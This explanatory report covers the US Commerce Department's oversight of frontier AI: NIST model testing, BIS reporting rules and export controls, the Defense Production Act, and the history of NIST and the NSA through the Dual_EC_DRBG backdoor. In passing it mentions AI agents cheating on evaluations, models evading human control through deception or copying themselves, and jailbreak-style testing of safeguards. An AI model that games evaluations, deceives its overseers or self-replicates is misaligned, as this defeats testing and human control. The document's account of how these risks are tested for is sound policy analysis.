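# The US Commerce Department's Role in Overseeing Frontier AI: Testing, Reporting and the Division of Work with Security Agencies

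## The Commerce offices involved and the powers they hold

The United States Department of Commerce handles trade, industry and measurement. Since 2023 it has also handled much of the US government's contact with the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its staff have tested models before release, proposed rules that would have required developers to report on their training runs, and restricted exports of AI technology. Commerce is not a security agency like the Defense Department, and in 2026 President Trump gave the lead on part of this work to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the White House.

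Two offices inside Commerce did most of its work overseeing frontier AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does measurement work and publishes standards, and companies work with it voluntarily. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports, and a company that ignores it can face prosecution. News reports often call both offices "Commerce", but readers can tell which one is meant by what it does, since NIST tests models and BIS demands licenses and survey responses.

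### Frontier models and their evaluation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 identified these models by the amount of computation used to train them. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose tested cyber capabilities pass a threshold set in a classified process. The order does not state the threshold, and the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the President gave agencies sixty days to determine it.

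Testers evaluate a model by giving it tasks and scoring what it does. For cyber capability, they might give it a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes code that exploits it. For biology, they might ask it to diagnose a failed laboratory procedure and compare its answer with a specialist's. They also test the safeguards by trying to talk the model into helping with something its developer has trained it to refuse. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before public release, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. A high score is weak evidence of skill if the model cheated, and the research blog of NIST's testing center has an article on AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

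Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities count as national-security matters because a small group could use them to cause serious harm. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, or help the hospital fix the flaw first. Making a biological or chemical weapon takes scarce expertise, and a model that could coach a novice through the work would make that expertise more widely available. Congress was worried about these harms before frontier models existed. In the export-control chapter of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), the purposes of control include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which include chemical and biological weapons, and preventing deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. The same chapter defines "dual-use" items as those with both civilian applications and military, terrorist,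 mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones, a description that frontier models fit fairly easily.

### Four offices in one department

NIST houses the center that tests models. Commerce called it the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as of November 2026, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. The page's list of duties is almost word for word the one in Commerce's June 2025 *Statement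 from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, with "SI" in place of "AI". Lutnick made the 2025 change by announcement, without an act of Congress, so a later secretary could presumably remake the center the same way.

BIS, by contrast, controls exports. It keeps the list of goods, software and technology that need an export license, decides on license applications and pursues violations. Lutnick's statement said the center would stay inside NIST and "collaborate and coordinate" with BIS, so the two offices work together but hold separate powers. A developer that shares a model with the center may reasonably wonder what the center will tell BIS about it.

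The other two offices matter less here. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration advises the President on communications policy and manages the federal government's use of radio frequencies. In 2024 it wrote the government's report on AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The International Trade Administration helps American firms sell abroad and investigates unfairly priced imports. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal for a new laboratory at Commerce, describes the department as central to the administration's AI plans because it combines trade, standards, science and export promotion. These roles can conflict, since one office promotes exports that another may forbid.

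| Office | Legal basis | Can it compel an AI developer? | Usual partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, with its testing center | NIST's founding statute of 1901, as Congress has since amended it; the center rests on department decisions | No | Developers; Defense, Energy and Homeland Security; the White House science office; intelligence agencies |
| BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; Defense Production Act for industry surveys | Yes: licenses, information, inspections, penalties | State, Defense and Energy; the Director of National Intelligence |
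| National Telecommunications and Information Administration | Its 1992 organization act | No | The Federal Communications Commission; agencies that use radio spectrum |
| International Trade Administration | A 1979 reorganization plan and trade statutes | Not over models; it can demand data in import cases | Exporters; the US Trade Representative; embassies |

### Voluntary standards and research agreements

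NIST works mainly through documents and agreements. Its guidelines describe good practice and are voluntary. One example from the center under its newest name is a set of practices for incident readiness when training and evaluating advanced systems, which NIST announced on its news page. Such a document gains force when someone else adopts it, as when a federal agency writes it into a purchasing contract.

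The agreements let the center see models before the public does. In 1986 Congress gave federal laboratories general authority to do joint research with companies and share staff, equipment and data. An agreement binds only the company that signs it, and NIST cannot fine a developer that declines to sign or later withdraws. The Congressional Research Service described the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, as giving NIST access to major new models before and after release. It also found gaps in the agreements, which did not provide for telling the public how testing went and did not cover every frontier company.

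When access is voluntary, a developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous has reason to explain how the model works and lend its engineers. A subpoena does not produce that kind of help. But voluntary access also lets the company least willing to be examined stay out.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 Korean War law for directing industry toward national defense. Its best-known powers let the President pay firms to expand production and require them to prioritize federal contracts, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The important part for AI is section 705, which lets the President collect information. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the President may require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the Act. In 2003,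 Congress added that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs those studies. Before BIS sends a survey to the companies it has picked, someone with authority must define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the government must confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. BIS tells recipients that section 705 and its own regulations require them to respond. If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance and punish refusal as contempt. A person who willfully fails to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, so the prison term is presumably the stronger deterrent. If a company requests confidentiality, its answers stay confidential unless the President finds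 that withholding them would harm the national defense.

Section 705 lets BIS collect information, but not block the release of an AI model or order a safety fix. The information must also serve the Act's purposes, and a developer could argue that regular reports on every large training run go well beyond a study of industrial capacity.

The Act has also needed repeated short extensions. Congress moved the end date for most of it from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a text from August, moved it again, to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap funding law in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities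 it extended. In April, the responsible House committee had approved a bill to extend the Act to 2031 by 41 votes to 0. But on 29 October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still described the December deadline for expiring programs as unresolved, with another short extension possible.

It is unclear whether BIS could still use section 705 after the Act lapsed. The section grants its power for as long as the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which suggests BIS could continue its surveys during that time. But the Code also lists section 705 among the provisions that the sunset clause ends, so a company could argue that BIS's power to survey it had ended with the Act.

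### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

The 2018 Act has no such time limit. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's analysis, calls it the permanent authority for the export regulations that BIS administers. The Act covers dual-use goods and technology. Weapons themselves fall under a separate law, the Arms Export Control Act, which the State Department administers.

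Under the definitions in the U.S. Code, an item may be a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending any of these abroad is an export. So is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, who can be an engineer on a work visa. AI companies employ many such engineers, so a control on a model could apply within the developer's own offices.

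The Secretary of Commerce, acting for the President, must keep a list of controlled items and require licenses where appropriate. BIS can attach conditions to a license, suspend it or revoke it, and can inspect and seize items. It can also require companies to provide information needed to run the controls, so it could still compel answers if the Defense Production Act lapsed, though only for export purposes. A willful violation of the export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, much heavier penalties than those under section 705.

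The Act lets BIS impose a license requirement without first writing a general rule, by informing a person "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a license. Practitioners call this notice an is-informed letter. It suits a fast-moving field because it can bind a company immediately. But it also lets BIS avoid explaining to everyone else which exports need a license, and that is in tension with Congress's stated policy that export controls be transparent and predictable.

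Congress required Commerce to fully consider the effect on the US economy before using controls, and acknowledged in the statute that American controls work less well when foreign suppliers offer the same thing. The larger limit is that the Act governs only transfers abroad or to foreign persons, with narrow exceptions for work that supports weapons such as missiles or chemical arms. BIS therefore could not use it to require a safety test for a model that only Americans will use within the United States. But few frontier models are limited to such use, and for a company with customers and staff from all over the world, a license requirement may amount to an order to stop.

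The description of Commerce as a "non-security" department does not fit the 2018 Act. National security is among the stated reasons for BIS's controls. The Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy in running them, and the President is also to rely on the Director of National Intelligence. The law also provides for security clearances for people at companies who need classified information to comply.

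### The security agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows how intrusions work and how to stop them. Under Executive Order 14409, its director determines which models are covered frontier models. Breaking Defense (2026) observed that the order does not detail how the agency will define them.

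The Defense Department is a large buyer and user of AI. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War, which is why recent orders address a "Secretary of War".

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks. It can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but its role with private operators of power grids or hospitals is mostly to advise and help.

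The Energy Department owns the laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons. Their scientists can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. Outside testers cannot safely be given that information, and parts of the testing have to be classified because a good set of questions with correct answers is itself secret. The intelligence agencies, which the Director of National Intelligence coordinates, contribute knowledge of what foreign governments and criminal groups are trying to do.

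Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA must build the classified tests and a voluntary framework for developers. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, who acts "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the initial draft lacked those words. Their addition gave Commerce's consulting role to NIST, its measurement agency. The order's section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, but nothing in the order impairs powers a department already holds by law. BIS therefore kept its licensing power under the 2018 Act, which the administration used against an Anthropic model in June 2026.

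## An earlier division of work: NIST and the NSA in computer security, 1987 to 2014

NIST and the NSA were two of the main agencies in the 2026 dispute over who should test AI models. Congress had already divided computer security between them in the 1980s. It gave NIST, the civilian agency, the final say over standards for unclassified government computers, while most of the expertise stayed at the NSA.

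### The Computer Security Act of 1987

In September 1984 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 145, which put the security of government computers largely under military management. It covered both classified information and unclassified information that the government considered sensitive. The NSA's director became "National Manager" for the field, and the NSA was to review and approve all security standards and equipment for these systems, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Issue Update on Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1995). An NSA official later wrote in a memo that his agency had "engineered" the directive and removed the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was called until 1988, from the work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, obtained the memo and quotes it in its *Computer Security Act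 of 1987*.

In October 1986 John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, issued a second directive that defined sensitive information very broadly, including economic, financial, industrial and agricultural data. Raymond Kammer, the bureau's deputy director, told Congress that there was "no data that anyone would spend money on" outside the definition, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill, *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). Database companies feared limits on what they could sell. Banks objected to the NSA's plan to stop certifying the Data Encryption Standard, the bureau's encryption method, which they used to protect money transfers. Poindexter's successor withdrew the second directive in March 1987 after negotiating with the House committees.

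Congress passed the bill that December anyway. Under the U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), the bureau wrote the security standards for sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers, including those that contractors ran for the government. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems and those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The Secretary of Commerce could make a standard compulsory for federal agencies. Only the President could overrule him, and had to do so personally, notify Congress and publish the decision. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only as far as it judged that they suited civilian needs.

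The NSA had opposed an earlier version of the bill, according to the CIA's June 1986 memo *Update on Computer Security Legislation*. The NSA's director, General William Odom, told the House committee that the 1987 bill would create a second program to do what his agency already did. Kammer supported the bill but acknowledged that the NSA had technical skills that the bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire.

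The House Government Operations Committee considered a compromise in which the NSA would write the technical guidelines and the bureau would have to use them. It objected that virtually all the research then under way was technical, so the bureau would be left with only administrative and physical security. The committee also thought the NSA was unfamiliar with the slow process of agreeing on standards with industry and international bodies. Congress therefore left the bureau in charge, although the NSA knew the subject better.

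### The 1989 memorandum

In March 1989 Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, and Vice Admiral William Studeman, the NSA's director, signed a memorandum of understanding on how to carry out the Act. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) reprints the text. NIST promised to ask for the NSA's help on all matters concerning cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical procedures that scramble data. It also promised to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without evaluating the systems again.

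The most disputed clause set up a six-member working group, three from each agency, to review security techniques before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go to the President through the National Security Council. Neither agency could act on the issue until it was resolved.

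Congress's auditors objected within weeks. In the General Accounting Office's testimony, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) argued that these terms gave the NSA more than the consulting role Congress intended. The NSA could stall a NIST project or take a proposed standard to the President before Commerce had issued it. The President could then stop the standard without giving Congress the notice that the Act required. The memorandum also listed research programs for the NSA but none for NIST.

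Kammer had described the agreement more mildly in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), calling it "a structure for discussions" where national security and civilian concerns conflicted. NIST also maintained that the working group would look only at proposed research and would have no power to approve standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could cause significant delay even if the group's role were that limited, and he recommended that the agencies write their understanding into the memorandum. He acknowledged that NIST might still exercise strong control in practice, but he saw in the text "an influence the act was designed to diminish".

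NIST's budget made strong control harder. For fiscal year 1995 it had $4.5 million of its own for computer security and another $2 million from other agencies, mainly the Defense Department. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, found that such outside money had covered 30 to 40 percent of the work since 1990. The office concluded in its 1994 review that changing the balance between NIST and the NSA, or increasing openness, would require clear policy guidance and oversight from Congress. People it interviewed also suggested giving NIST more money.

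### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls with an algorithm called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and classified. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury. Police with legal authority to wiretap a call could obtain both halves and listen in.

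NIST published the scheme as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although most public comments opposed it. Outsiders could not examine Skipjack, so the government invited five cryptographers to study it in secret. They found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut, but they relied partly on the NSA's evaluation. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in another part of the design. Each call carried a data field that let police identify the chip's key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected the field. A user could forge the field by trial and error and keep the strong encryption while preventing police from decrypting the call.

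Few people outside government bought Clipper phones, and the distrust Clipper caused affected other policies too. In January 1995 the leaders of a forum of federal computer security managers objected to a White House staff plan that would have put classified and unclassified systems under one committee, with the NSA as its secretariat. Citing Clipper and the 1984 directive, they wrote that the private sector "deeply mistrusts the intentions of the government" in this field. They also doubted that the NSA's skills would suit civilian agencies, because the NSA specialized in protecting secrets at almost any cost, while civilian agencies mostly needed affordable systems that kept running and held accurate data.

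### Encryption exports move to Commerce

Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption products as munitions. A company that wanted to sell an email encryption program abroad generally needed a license, and the State Department reviewed each application with technical advice from the Defense Department. Commerce handled only products with narrower uses, such as cash machines. In May 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended that the government relax these controls progressively. It also concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without access to classified material.

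President Clinton moved export licensing for commercial encryption to Commerce by executive order that November. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, took over at the end of the year. Security still had a large role under the order, as the Defense Department could review applications and the Justice Department gained a say. Clinton also ruled out the usual argument that a control is pointless when foreign companies sell the same product.

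In January 2000 Commerce began allowing companies to export most retail encryption products, whatever their strength, after a one-time technical review. Exporters sent copies of their review requests to the NSA. Moving encryption export controls to a civilian department probably helped, because Commerce also had to consider lost sales. But the move alone does not explain the change, because companies were also lobbying hard, foreign competitors were gaining, and programmers were challenging the controls in court.

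### The Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST meanwhile needed a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard. IBM had designed that method in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and critics long suspected that the agency had planted a weakness in the method's internal tables. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. An IBM designer later confirmed that his team had known of the attack and kept quiet at the NSA's request. The NSA's advice on the tables had been good, but outsiders couldn't tell for some fifteen years. The keys, however, were so short that in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found one in under three days.

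NIST ran an open competition for the replacement. It called for entries in September 1997 and required designers to publish their algorithms and allow free use worldwide. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998. Cryptographers then spent two years attacking each other's designs in print and at public conferences, and NIST cut the field to five. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and issued the final standard in November 2001.

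The NSA also reviewed the finalists and tested how fast they would run in hardware, and NIST published the hardware results. But people could trust Rijndael without trusting the NSA, because the designers of competing algorithms had a strong incentive to find a flaw in it and had failed. In 2003 the government approved the algorithm for protecting classified information as well.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

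NIST issued its 2006 guidance on random-number generators without holding a competition. These generators are used to make encryption keys, so an attacker who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys. One of the four methods NIST recommended, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it computes *s*Q and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then computes *s*P and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

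Suppose whoever picked the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate of *s*Q, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities in moments. Multiplying the right point by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, whose coordinate is the next secret number. The attacker can then predict all the output until the user adds fresh randomness.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out publicly in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*, but no one outside the NSA could rule it out, because the agency had supplied P and Q without showing how it chose them. Emails that NIST later released suggest that its staff had asked about Q as early as 2004. They were told that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way to generate it and did not want the matter discussed publicly. NIST kept the method in its guidance.

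In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor into the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST then advised the public to stop using the generator, and it withdrew its support in April 2014. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) noted that suspicion had kept the generator out of wide use. But RSA had made it the default in a commercial security library. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so, and RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

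NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review how it made cryptographic standards. Seven experts examined the records, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption method, and Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer. They found procedural weaknesses that had let the generator into NIST's standards. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* summed up the causes as too little expertise inside NIST and too much trust in the NSA. The experts' assignment did not cover the NSA's processes, so they could not determine whether anyone there had known *d*.

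In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, involve academics and industry, document its decisions openly and hold competitions where appropriate. Its recommendations on the NSA were less drastic than FCW's headline. NIST could keep seeking the agency's advice, but it had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". The committee also asked NIST's managers to seek changes to any requirement to work with the NSA that hindered NIST's independent judgment. NIST explained that a 2002 statute directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA.

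### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

NIST needed the NSA's knowledge throughout these years, and the competition let it use that knowledge without losing outsiders' trust. NIST lost their trust with Clipper and Dual_EC_DRBG, when it endorsed NSA work that it could not fully explain to them. The warning about Dual_EC_DRBG was public for six years before NIST acted on it, so publication alone was not enough. NIST also needed staff with the skill and standing to challenge the NSA.

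AI tests are harder for outsiders to check than cryptographic standards. A standard is a public document, and Shumow and Ferguson needed little more than its text to find the problem. A frontier model usually belongs to a company that keeps its weights private, and some of the test questions are secret too. Outsiders often cannot repeat an evaluation or even read its results, and AI testing has no obvious equivalent to an open competition.

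Testers of AI models also have less time. NIST took more than four years to choose and issue an encryption standard that has lasted for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months. Because fewer outsiders can catch a mistake, a civilian testing center probably needs more expertise of its own than NIST had in cryptography.

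## The first reporting requirement, October 2023 to January 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which again gave a civilian department the larger role, this time for AI. It put Commerce in charge of writing testing guidelines and collecting reports from the companies that train the largest models. An executive order instructs federal officials but cannot bind a company by itself, so Commerce relied on the survey power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act for the reports. By the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, BIS had surveyed developers and proposed a permanent rule but had not put it into force.

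### How the order divided the work

Under the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The red-teaming guidelines did not cover AI inside national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from developers and propose reporting rules for cloud companies, and BIS took on both jobs.

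Biden assigned the Energy Department the testing that depends on knowledge of weapons. The department had to build tools for judging whether a model's output could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats, or with attacks on infrastructure and energy supplies. It could do this work only to guard against those threats, and it also had to develop safeguards.

Homeland Security had 180 days to study how AI might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its report to the President had to include recommendations on regulating the models that posed such risks. The department also had to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security and include NIST's guidance in its advice to operators of critical infrastructure. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. Both departments had to try using AI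 to find and fix flaws in government software, Defense on national security systems and Homeland Security on the rest.

Security agencies therefore had many tasks, but few involved supervising developers. Commerce had to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence on which models and computing clusters the reporting requirement should cover, but it collected the reports itself. The order's section on safety and security gave the NSA no task of its own. The Treasury's main task under that section was to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cyber risks.

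### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, generally by predicting parts of the data from the rest, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and were useful in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks on a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

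A company cannot be sure before training whether its model will fit that description. The order therefore set numerical thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own:

- **Models in general:** training with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.
- **Biological models:** training with more than 10^23 operations, using primarily biological sequence data such as DNA or protein sequences.
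- **Computing clusters:** machines in a single data center, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A developer above the threshold had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protected physically and against cyberattacks. It had to share its red-teaming results and describe what it had done to fix the problems they revealed.

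NIST's guidelines would eventually govern the reporting of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote them, companies had to report any tests they had run on a few specified dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not expressly require companies to run these tests, so a developer that ran few of them might have had little to report.

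Owners of large clusters had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power. This applied even to owners that trained no models themselves, such as companies that rent their machines to others.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. They count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the approximation:

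compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.02 × 10^26. That is just above the reporting threshold, so its developer would have had to report it.

Suppose a developer trains a general model that just reaches the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, on a cluster that exactly meets the order's cluster threshold, a peak of 10^20 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a real training run might use 40 percent of that peak, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, training would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable general model in roughly a month.

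The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 850 billion tokens of genetic data would cross it, and the same cluster could train that model in about 42 minutes. A laboratory with a thousandth of the cluster's computing power would need 29 days, and would have had to report the model but not its computers.

The threshold left some room for argument because the order did not say which numerical precision to count, and a chip can do more operations per second with less precise numbers. An Nvidia H100, a leading training chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit ones. A cluster could therefore reach the threshold with around 100,000 H100s counted at 16-bit precision, or around 50,000 at 8-bit.

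### The survey of January 2024

Biden's executive order gave Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The notice describing the survey in the Federal Register (2024) gives neither the number of recipients nor any results. The answers are confidential, so the public cannot judge whether the government learned more from them than it could have from voluntary answers. The survey also covered only one point in time, while the order called for information "on an ongoing basis".

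### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS proposed a permanent reporting system on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. The proposal covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. It could apply to universities and research centers as well as businesses.

Anyone in that group would have had to email BIS each quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring or building a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and an April notice would have had to include plans up to 15 October.

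BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. The questions would cover the subjects in section 4.2, plus "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS presented the "other information" category as required by the order, but section 4.2(a)(i) does not list it. The addition would have let BIS ask about almost any danger a model posed.

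If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to send a corrected version, and BIS could keep sending it back until it was complete. A company had seven days to answer requests for clarification but could ask for more time. A developer that stopped doing reportable work would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop reporting to BIS.

The six-month look-ahead mattered because training can be quick. Suppose a company decided on 20 April to start the 29-day run in the example above, and began on 1 May. It would finish at the end of May, report the run on 15 July and perhaps answer BIS's questions in mid-August. If it had decided two weeks earlier, it would have told BIS about the run in its April notice, before training began. It would not have needed permission in either case, because BIS proposed no power to delay a run or a release.

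BIS also changed some of the order's thresholds. It raised the network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so a company could no longer have avoided reporting by spreading fast-connected machines across several sites. BIS left biological models above 10^23 operations to a separate survey. It also applied the general threshold to a "training run", whereas the order had counted the computing power used to train a model. A developer that trained one model in several stages, each below 10^26 operations, might have argued that it had nothing to report.

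BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected the new survey to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work, a small cost compared with training a frontier model. *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a note by the law firm Hinckley Allen, warned that companies risked civil and criminal penalties if they failed to comply.

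### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, argued that parts of the order went beyond the President's powers under the Act. It read the Act's definition of "national defense" narrowly and pointed to earlier presidents' use of the law in tangible supply and production crises. In its view, Biden had turned a law about supplying the military into a means of regulating AI.

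BIS answered that the defense industry was coming to depend on AI. Manufacturers already used AI models in aircraft, satellites and security software, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply more capable ones. It needed test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military relied on. BIS added that foreign adversaries and non-state groups might use such models to develop weapons, and that the defense industry had to prepare for that.

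The wording of section 705 helps BIS because it lets the President judge what information is "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act. The Act's definition of national defense also covers homeland security and directly related activities.

But BIS's description of its usual surveys supports the critics' case. Most cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production. Questions about how many companies can build frontier models, and how well they guard them, are fairly similar. A standing duty to report whether a model can copy itself is much less so, and BIS needed more steps to connect it to military supply. No court appears to have settled the matter before the order ended.

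### Computing power as a measure of risk

A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts, but it can measure dangerous capabilities only once there is a model to test. Computing power is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", which suggests the order targeted the next generation of models.

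The threshold could miss capable models because developers keep finding ways to train them with less computation. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called V3 that used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of leading American models. The rule would not have applied to a Chinese company working in China, but an American developer using the same methods could also have stayed below the threshold.

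Another gap came from models that give better answers when they work longer on each question, such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. The computing power they use to answer does not count as training, although it can make them considerably more capable. BIS's definition of training did include the fine-tuning that developers do after the main run.

Biden's order accounted for some of this by setting the lower threshold for biological models and requiring Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. A company whose harmless model exceeded the threshold would also have lost little, since it only had to answer questions. But a dangerous model below the threshold would have gone unreported, and any single threshold low enough to remove that risk would also have covered many harmless models.

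### Whether BIS should have held the safety data

BIS was a practical choice to collect the reports because it could compel answers and keep them confidential. NIST had more expertise in testing, but its new AI Safety Institute needed developers to see it as a partner.

A developer could still worry that a frank account of a model's dangers might be used to justify restricting it, because the bureau that collected the reports also decided what the developer could export. BIS placed the reporting rule in its regulations on industry surveys and listed an official in the office that handles industrial-base matters as the contact. This separated the reports somewhat from export licensing, but that office and the licensing office answered to the same leadership. The proposal did not explicitly bar BIS from using the reports when it wrote export controls.

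The reported information could also be stolen. A frontier developer's security plans and red-teaming results would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, whichever department held them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about Trump's 2026 order, noting that concentrating model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

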